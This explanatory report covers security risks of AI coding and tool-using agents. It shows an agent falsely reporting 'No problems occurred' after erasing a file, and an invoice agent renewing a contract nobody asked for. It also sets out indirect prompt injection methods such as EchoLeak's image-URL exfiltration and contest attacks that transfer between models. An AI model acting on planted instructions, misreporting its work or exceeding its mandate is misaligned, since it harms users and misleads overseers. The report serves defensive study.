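# Security risks of AI systems that execute code and use tools, and the disclosure of their vulnerabilities

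## How AI agents run code and use tools

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, see the results and continue. A chatbot without tools can only return text, which a person then uses or ignores. An agent can open files, run programs, search the web and send data to other services, often on a machine that also holds its user's passwords and private documents. A mistake or deception that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent delete a user's folder or leak a key.

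Agents that write and repair software are the most common kind on people's own machines, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The model inside such an agent takes in text and produces more text, but does not act on the computer directly. A program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, carries out the operations that the model requests and enforces permissions. The AI company Anthropic says of its own coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." When a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, the agent can run any command that the developer could type, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

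### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop shows each product's average rating. A customer reports in the public issue list for the shop's code that the page fails to load for products with no ratings, and the report is numbered issue 214. The shop's developer starts an agent in the project folder and asks it to fix issue 214.

The harness first assembles the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The input is a list that ends with the developer's sentence. The items before it are general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of which files and network connections shell commands may use, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder. Each tool definition gives a name, a plain-language description and the parameters the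 tool accepts. The shell tool runs commands much as a terminal would, and its parameters include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness sends everything to the server that hosts the model, where software arranges the items into one prompt and converts it into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text.

The model's output is then either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that the harness carries out. Here the model has only an issue number to go on, so a sensible first output is a request for the issue's text, in a form like this:

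```
{ "type": "function_call",
  "name": "get_issue",
  "arguments": { "number": 214 },
  "call_id": "call_1" }
```

These lines are text in an agreed format, and nothing happens outside the model until the harness acts on them. The harness first compares them with its permission rules. In Claude Code, a rule can deny a call, ask the user about it or allow it. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Users can also attach hooks, small programs of their own that the harness runs at fixed points, for instance to block a call before it starts. If the harness refuses a call, the session continues and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

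If the call passes, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the list, and queries the model again. Each query is independent, so the harness has to resend anything from earlier rounds that the model should take into account. In Codex, the new prompt begins with the entire old prompt, unchanged. The model's input now includes the customer's description of the bug, a few lines below the developer's request.

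The rest of the session repeats the cycle.

| Pass | What the model outputs | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Requests to read `ratings.py` and its tests | The harness checks the file paths, reads the files and appends their contents |
| 3 | An edit that handles the case of zero ratings before the division | The harness checks the edit against its rules and writes it to disk |
| 4 | A request to run the project's tests | The harness obtains approval if its rules require it, starts the test program and appends what the program prints |
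| 5 | A message, with no tool call, reporting that the bug is fixed | The harness shows the message and ends the loop |

The model chooses which file to open, what to change and when to stop, with no script setting the order. In a sample session in Anthropic's guide, the task is to fix failing tests in a login module. The model runs the tests, finds three failures and reads two files. Then, in a single pass, it makes the edit and reruns the tests.

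The harness's makers wrote the tools for reading and editing files, so the harness can inspect the path in every call to them. The test command in pass 4 instead starts a separate program, which executes the project's code, including the line the model has just written and any outside packages the project loads. Zhong and colleagues point out that the rules for built-in tools do not apply to what such a program does.

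The closing message in pass 5 is also model output, not a log. Zhong and colleagues cite an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. To find out whether the tests passed, a developer should read the test program's output in pass 4.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once, and each file and test result uses some of it. When a long session nears the limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which can leave out instructions from early in the session. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and found instructions lost this way in 28 of them. Anthropic's remedy is to keep lasting rules in a project file, CLAUDE.md, which the harness inserts again on every request.

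### Tools and instructions from other suppliers

The tool that fetched issue 214 probably did not come with the harness. Many agents get such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools. It may run on the developer's own machine, where the harness starts it, or on a company's computers elsewhere. Its tool definitions join the same list as the built-in ones. In Bolin's example, a weather forecast tool from an MCP server appears alongside Codex's own shell tool. The server's supplier writes the tool's description, which the model reads as part of its input.

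When the model outputs a call to one of these tools, the harness sends the server a message naming the tool and its arguments, and the server runs the tool. The harness's protections may not cover the server. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

The version of the Model Context Protocol released on 28 July 2026 made each request self-contained and put the tool's name in a header, so a company's network gateway can allow or refuse calls by name without parsing the rest of the message. According to the release announcement, the main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how many people use the protocol, but it does show how much software now includes it.

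A skill extends an agent in a simpler way. It is a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The shop's developer might keep one that explains how to set up a test database and includes a script to do it. The Agent Skills documentation describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent adds the full instructions to the model's input. It then follows them and may run the scripts. Someone who installs a stranger's skill therefore lets the agent follow that stranger's instructions and possibly run their code.

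### Approval, and runs with nobody watching

In the table, the harness "obtains approval" before it runs the tests. How it does this depends on the permission mode. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content. The developer can also write a rule that allows the test command in advance, so the harness runs it without a prompt.

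Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. More recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless a user or an organisation has chosen otherwise. As a result, checking a tool call now often involves a model's judgement, though a fixed rule that denies a tool still blocks it in every mode. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety."

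Many agents also run unattended, typically in a build pipeline, a service that builds and tests a project automatically whenever someone changes it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes one such setup on GitHub, where many projects keep their code and issues. The shop's developer could mention @claude in a comment on issue 214. GitHub would then start a machine and copy the project onto it, and Claude Code would run the same loop there and push its changes back. A project can also give the agent a fixed prompt and start it on a schedule or whenever someone proposes a change.

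For such a run, the machine needs a key or token for paid use of the model, and the agent needs permission to read and write the project's code, issues and proposed changes. Anthropic's standard GitHub app requests more permissions than these, including write access to the files that define the pipeline, because several Anthropic products share the app. GitHub does not let an owner accept only some of them, but an organisation can create its own app with the three permissions the agent needs.

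The owner has to settle approvals before an unattended run, because no one will be there to answer a prompt. Since version 2.1.302, an unattended run of Claude Code with no permission mode set refuses any call that needs approval, unless a rule or a program supplied by the owner approves it. Anthropic also lets only people with write access to the project start a run from an issue or a proposed change, and it blocks bots from doing so, though the owner can relax both restrictions. These restrictions apply only to whoever starts the run, so the agent reads what the customer wrote in issue 214 whether or not the customer has access to the project.

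### Instructions and data in the same text

By the time the tests pass, the model's input contains the harness maker's instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's request, the customer's issue, the project's code and the output of the test program. The harness records where each item came from. Codex labels messages with roles, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. But the model receives the labels and messages as one sequence of tokens, and how much the labels influence it depends on its training. No separate mechanism stops the model from acting on a sentence in the customer's issue as if the developer had written it.

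Programmers have a dependable fix for a similar database problem called SQL injection. Suppose the shop's website lets visitors search for a product by name. If a programmer builds the database command, written in the language SQL, by pasting in the visitor's words, a visitor who types something that looks like a command can change what the database does. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs and sends the visitor's words separately, as a value. The database then only compares those words with product names, even if they look like a command.

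Language models have no equivalent of the placeholders that separate data from instructions in a parameterised SQL query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'." He accepts that developers can make an attack harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to prioritise its real instructions. But he doubts that these methods will ever prevent prompt injection as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and he recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

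Even a better kind of model would face a difficulty in the bug fix, because the developer wants the agent to take some direction from the issue, which a stranger wrote. If the customer wrote "open a product with no ratings and reload the page", following that instruction is part of the job. The shop's search box is different because no honest visitor needs it to accept commands. An attacker can also write instructions in an issue. Instructions that an attacker plants in content an agent reads while working for someone else are called indirect prompt injection.

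### Terms for flaws and their repair

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. For example, a harness has a vulnerability if it misreads certain commands and runs them despite a rule that denies them. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. Zhong and colleagues use "exploit" for reports that demonstrate a path of attack. Of their 290 reports, 49 were exploits, 158 described confirmed harm, and 83 described a flaw without showing any effect.

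A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, in this case by correcting the code that matches commands against rules. An advisory is a public notice of which versions of a product have a flaw and what users should do about it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which scanners and security teams use to track it across products and reports. Only 11 of the 290 reports came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs, while 205 came from GitHub issues, the kind of page where the shop's customer reported the missing ratings.

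## Who can attack an agent, and through what

A threat model lists a system's assets, the entry points for outside material, the people who might use them to attack, and the trust boundaries, where material passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. For the shop's bug-fixing agent, the assets include the shop's code, the passwords and keys on the developer's machine, any customer records there, and the right to push changes to the project. The entry points are issue 214, the outside packages that the tests load, the output of those tests, the descriptions and results of MCP tools, and any skills the developer has installed. The most important trust boundary is between the issue and the model's input. A stranger can only write text in the issue, but once the model reads that text, it can lead to commands that run with the developer's rights.

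OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) analyzes a similar case. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI traces the path from the low-trust text to the harmful effect, then looks for a control on that path that does not depend on the model's behavior. Here, a package policy blocks the installation, and the agent's permissions let it propose a change but not merge it into the main code.

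The guide also introduces an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. If the agent can push to the shop's main branch and every change there goes live, that outcome is a malicious shop page. If a colleague must approve each change, the outcome is a bad proposal, plus anything the agent's commands have already read or sent, which the approval step can't undo.

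### Strangers, suppliers, users and the agent itself

A stranger can attack someone else's agent just by writing text that the agent may read, such as an issue on a public project, an email or a web page. The effect can outlast the session if the agent keeps a memory between tasks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, warns that an agent can keep acting on a planted falsehood long after the original source is gone.

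A tool supplier can attack an agent through the text that the model reads or the code that runs. The attack may come from a malicious supplier, or through an honest one that has lost control of an account or an update. The company behind the model is also a supplier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes models with deliberately placed backdoors among the risks particular to agents.

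A malicious user has permission to use the agent and tries to make it do what its owner forbids. This attacker hardly matters while the shop's developer is the only user, since the developer could run any of the agent's commands directly. It would matter if the shop put a support agent with access to everyone's orders on its website, because any customer could then ask to see another customer's orders.

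An agent can also break its limits with no attacker involved. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls serious cases of this kind "control incidents". ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) In a control incident, the agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, without direction from the operator or an attacker. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count them as control incidents.

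A deleted folder could result from a planted instruction or from the agent's own shortcut, so an investigator needs a record of what the model read. Screening issues for hostile text doesn't stop an agent from finding its own way around a rule, but limiting which folders it can write to helps in both cases. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so a weakness is worth fixing even if no outsider knows about it.

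### The confused deputy

The stranger who writes in issue 214 has no rights on the developer's machine, so the attack consists of getting the agent to use its own rights there on the stranger's behalf. This pattern is called the confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that folder.

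Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused file names in other people's folders, it would block customers who had good reasons to use them. If it refused the name of the billing file, the folder's other sensitive files would remain exposed unless someone added each one to the list, including any that arrived later. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company but had no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

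Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

A coding agent that runs under its user's account is in the compiler's position. If a sentence in the issue leads the model to request a file of keys, the operating system allows the request because it comes from the developer's account. The operating system doesn't check who wanted the action. The agent's case is harder than the compiler's because a request can come from any sentence the agent reads, while a customer's file name reached the compiler in one known place, where a programmer could require a capability.

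The security company Semgrep recommends capabilities for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (Semgrep, 2026). Adopting them takes more than rewriting a list of permissions, because access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. For the bug fix, the developer could approximate capabilities by giving the agent a credential that can read issue 214 and write to one branch of one project, and by keeping everything else off the machine. The agent could not then reach the keys, even if text in the issue told it to. But such text could still lead the agent to make a harmful change to the shop's code, because the agent needs permission to change that code to do its job.

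### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that could carry an attacker's instructions, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three. The last is easy to overlook, because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can send data to whoever runs the site.

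Willison lists 17 flaws found in commercial products since April 2023, including one in GitHub's official MCP server. That server could read both private repositories and public issues, which an attacker might have written, and it could publish what it found in a proposed change. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They cannot do that for a user who combines tools from several suppliers that together have the same abilities. Willison also distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

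Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes that rule, which dates from 2019: code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

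- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or the owner has "another reliable means of validation". The addition of "change state" is important because, as Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers*, the trifecta covers only the theft of data, while an agent with tools can do other and worse things.

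The agent in the bug fix fails both tests because it reads an issue written by a stranger, runs on a machine with passwords and private files, and can edit code and use the network. The developer could try to remove any one of these three conditions.

To remove the untrusted input, the developer would have to describe the bug in their own words and never let the agent open the issue. Meta's example of an internal coding agent takes this approach, filtering everything the agent reads by author. The shop's agent would still take in outside packages and tool results, and it could no longer handle customers' reports by itself.

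The developer could remove the sensitive access by running the agent on a fresh machine that holds only a copy of the code, but an unattended agent would still have its model key and write access. Meta's wording does not make clear whether write access to a shop's code makes the project a "sensitive system". Such access should count, because otherwise the rule would let an agent that reads strangers' text change the shop unsupervised.

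Fixing a bug changes state, so the developer can't remove the third property entirely but can control it. The agent can work on a copy with no network access, and a person can read the finished change before it leaves that copy. This is the most practical of the three options, but it depends on the reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode gives much of the reviewer's job to a second model. Meta calls oversight by other agents a subject for continuing research and prefers human approval and conventional software controls for now. By that standard, a session in auto mode that reads an issue filed by a stranger needs some further check to satisfy the rule.

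Even a developer who follows both rules remains exposed to some harms.

| Harm during the bug fix | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the issue leads the agent to post a key in a public comment | Covers it | Covers it |
| Text in the issue leads the agent to switch off a security test | Misses it, since no data leaves | Covers it, if the shop's code counts as sensitive |
| Text in the issue leads the agent to report a fix that does not work | Misses it | Misses it, as a lower-consequence outcome |
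| The agent deletes a folder by mistake | Misses it | Misses it |
| An MCP server's own code copies files within its reach | Misses it | Misses it, since that code runs outside the agent |

Meta acknowledges several of these gaps and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also applies to only one session at a time. If an agent saves a note after reading a stranger's text, the developer has to treat that note as untrustworthy input in the next session. Otherwise the attack can pass from one session to the next even though the agent satisfies the rule in both.

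### Two catalogues and a formal definition

The Rule of Two helps an owner decide whether an agent may run unsupervised. A team reviewing a whole product also needs a list of what to check, and OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of web security risks, published one in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications as the work of hundreds of experts, with entries that respond to real incidents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives categories that include goal hijack, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. For the shop, goal hijack points to the issue, supply chain vulnerabilities to the outside packages, and unexpected code execution to the test command. Communication between agents doesn't apply because the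 shop has only one agent. A team can use such a list to catch a risk it forgot, but not to determine whether a particular tool call is an attack.

MITRE ATLAS is more useful for planning tests. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains this public catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer intrusions. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or copying its data, and a technique is a way to achieve that goal. A team can combine entries into a rehearsed attack to see which control stops it, and later use the same labels to describe a real incident. OpenAI recommends ATLAS and ATT&CK for testing how untrusted input could lead to a consequential action.

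A formal definition has to separate an attack from ordinary work that looks identical. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which is routine in a cleanup that the user wants and destructive when a stranger plants it. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context, and define the context at step *t* as

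$$C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$$

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr* the actions and results so far, *M* the agent's memory, *E* the state of the systems around it, *S* the sources that are authenticated at that moment, and *G* a graph of which sources may access which others. An action is secure only if four conditions hold together:

- task alignment: the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised;
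- action alignment: this particular action serves that objective;
- source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source;
- data isolation: information flows only where permissions allow.

Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If the agent obeys a request in issue 214 to read a file of keys, that is an injection. Obeying the customer's request to open a product with no ratings and reload the page is not, because reloading the page helps to fix the bug. Under an older definition, which treats any prompt inside data as an attack, both requests would count as attacks.

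The harmless request also shows why source authorisation is hard to check. All four conditions hold if the agent reloads the page because the developer asked it to fix issue 214, but source authorisation fails if it does so because of the customer's sentence, even though nothing has gone wrong. Telling these cases apart requires what Siu and colleagues call an instruction attribution function, which identifies the inputs whose instructions the agent followed. They present it as a theoretical requirement, since this information is not explicitly available and would have to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

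A developer can therefore use this definition to judge a product sold as a filter, but can't use the definition itself as a filter. A detector that examines only the wording of a text can't distinguish an instruction to delete a file that the user wanted from one that an attacker planted, however well it is trained. The framework excludes attackers who tamper with a model's training or modify code directly, so it doesn't cover a supplier's malicious script.

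### What NIST has asked for and issued

NIST began its 2026 work on agents in January, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked developers, deployers and security researchers which threats are unique to agents, how well existing defences work, how to assess a particular agent, and how to restrict and monitor the environments where agents act. It also asked how far an agent's unwanted actions can be undone, and which disclosures about a system might themselves create vulnerabilities. The questions did not cover the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

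In February CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led technical standards. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported that a main concern was identity and authorisation, which covers how a system recognises an agent, limits its permissions and records what it did. A separate NIST centre released a concept paper on the same problem, with comments due in April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that none of this was binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence purchasing requirements and what regulators expect.

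CAISI's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in May, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting, and they asked the government for guidance on implementation. People choose whether to answer such requests, and many who do have products to sell, so their agreement is weak evidence about how large the threats are.

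In October CAISI, by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, joined the NSA and CISA in issuing more specific advice, the ten key practices on control incidents. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop it quickly. Later that month NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on identity and authorisation for agents.

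On 9 November NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a new edition of its classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The final version could give government and industry a shared vocabulary for the attacks that OWASP and MITRE already catalogue.

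### Who is responsible for which part

The Frontier Model Forum assigns work to whoever controls each part of the system. Model developers should anticipate how people will deploy their models and keep improving defences against prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool misuse. Deployers, who put an agent into service, can isolate it, restrict its access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs. Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant, and broader permissions allow more damage. The Forum's list defines tool and harness providers but gives them no duties.

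OpenAI makes companies responsible for checking the tools they adopt. A company should keep an inventory of approved tools, know who owns each one, and review any update that adds a new action before an agent can use it. Other responsibilities depend on who runs the harness. If a provider runs it, the provider secures the service and keeps each customer's data separate, while the company decides who may use the agent, what the agent can access and when it needs approval. If the company runs the harness, it is also responsible for the agent's working environment and credentials. In either case, OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome.

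That division suits a company that sells agents, but it also has a practical reason. In the bug fix, the shop's developer works alone on a laptop and is both deployer and user. Anthropic can train the model and build permission rules into Claude Code, but it did not choose the passwords on the laptop. The supplier of the MCP server handles only the calls that reach it. Only the developer can know that one session combines a stranger's issue, a folder of keys and an open network connection. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that approval prompts are enough for such a developer, because people who click through them may create only an "illusion of oversight".

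## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection doesn't require a bug in the harness. If the model treats an attacker's sentence in issue 214 as part of its task, it outputs an ordinary tool call, which the harness carries out if its rules allow it.

Researchers first studied the direct form of the attack, in which the attacker types to the model. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) divided it into goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task, and prompt leaking, which reveals its hidden instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues then gave the first systematic description of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Reddy and Gujral recount in *EchoLeak* (2025) that the 2023 paper showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot reading the page override its rules, so the attacker didn't need access to the chatbot.

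A hijacked chatbot could do harm by misleading its user, for instance by asking for a password, while a hijacked agent can do the damage directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that marks a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses it. In another example, a coding agent that should be fixing a bug adds a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. Both actions resemble the agent's normal work, and the agent's closing message, which is all that many users read, can look normal too.

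### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a worker's questions using the emails and files the worker can open. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the worker a single email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. When the worker asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents, all of which went into the same model input. Instructions in the email led the model to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The worker's application loads such images automatically, and the request for the image carried the details to the attacker. Researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the worker only had to use Copilot in the normal way and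 did not have to click a link.

Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack, but Reddy and Gujral identify a gap in each of three controls. A classifier that looked for planted instructions missed an email worded like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing a link. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere.

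Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, before either company published anything. Customers didn't need to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove some links and images from outside content, and an option to exclude outside messages from Copilot in certain contexts. These measures limit what reaches the model and how data can leave, but they don't make the model better at recognising instructions from outsiders.

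Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That is doubtful, because Willison's list of flaws in commercial products goes back to April 2023 and only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak. Its severity is also debatable. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

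The same paper describes Shadowleak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could lead the agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

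### Measuring how often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became a standard test. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking), each with its own tools. The agent is given a legitimate task and, while doing it, reads text containing an attacker's instruction to do something else. If the agent completes the attacker's task, this counts as a hijacking. AgentDojo includes ready-made attacks, which makes models easy to compare but also lets a model score well by resisting well-known attacks.

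*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST's centre CAISI in January 2025, showed how misleading such a score could be. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

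CAISI also added more harmful goals to the test, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger or running a program from an untrusted address, which would let an attacker run any code on the user's machine. The agent often complied. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average gives sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as running a malicious script.

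The largest published test is a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the two government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with specialised tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a realistic session and gave the attacker one place to insert text, such as a code comment or the body of an email. The attacker could read the session so far and knew which harmful action to aim for.

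In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a model judged that the agent's closing message hid it from the user. After the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts had succeeded, about 3%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

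The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, at least one attack eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 main scenarios against Opus 4.5, more than a third, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training affect resistance to attacks more than general ability does.

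The researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because a real attacker would rarely see the agent's session or know the names of its tools. The contest also left out attackers who can adapt over several exchanges with an agent. Its percentages are based on beginners' rough drafts as well as experts' polished attacks, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting break-ins.

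Afterwards, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The few that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model the shop's agent runs on can therefore develop attacks against a strong model and expect them to work on the agent too.

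Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, a contest that pays people to attack production harnesses and report the flaws they find. This should test something closer to the risk users face, because a real harness has permission rules that can stop a tool call after the model has been misled.

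### What a low rate means over many attempts

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Here *n* counts only the hostile texts the agent reads. An attacker reaches an even chance after about 69 attempts at a rate of 1%, and after about 693 at 0.1%, so cutting the rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but a small one if it only requires sending another email.

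Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks in which Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. CAISI found a similar gap when it repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula applied to the 57% average predicts near certainty.

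Differences between scenarios can explain such gaps. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of an agent's scenarios and never in the other half. The average rate is 1%, and with that rate the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But after 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of them, because more attempts don't help in the half where attacks never succeed. The formula gives too high an answer whenever it uses the average rate of scenarios that differ in this way.

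An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. CAISI raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by studying one model. In the Gray Swan contest, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it.

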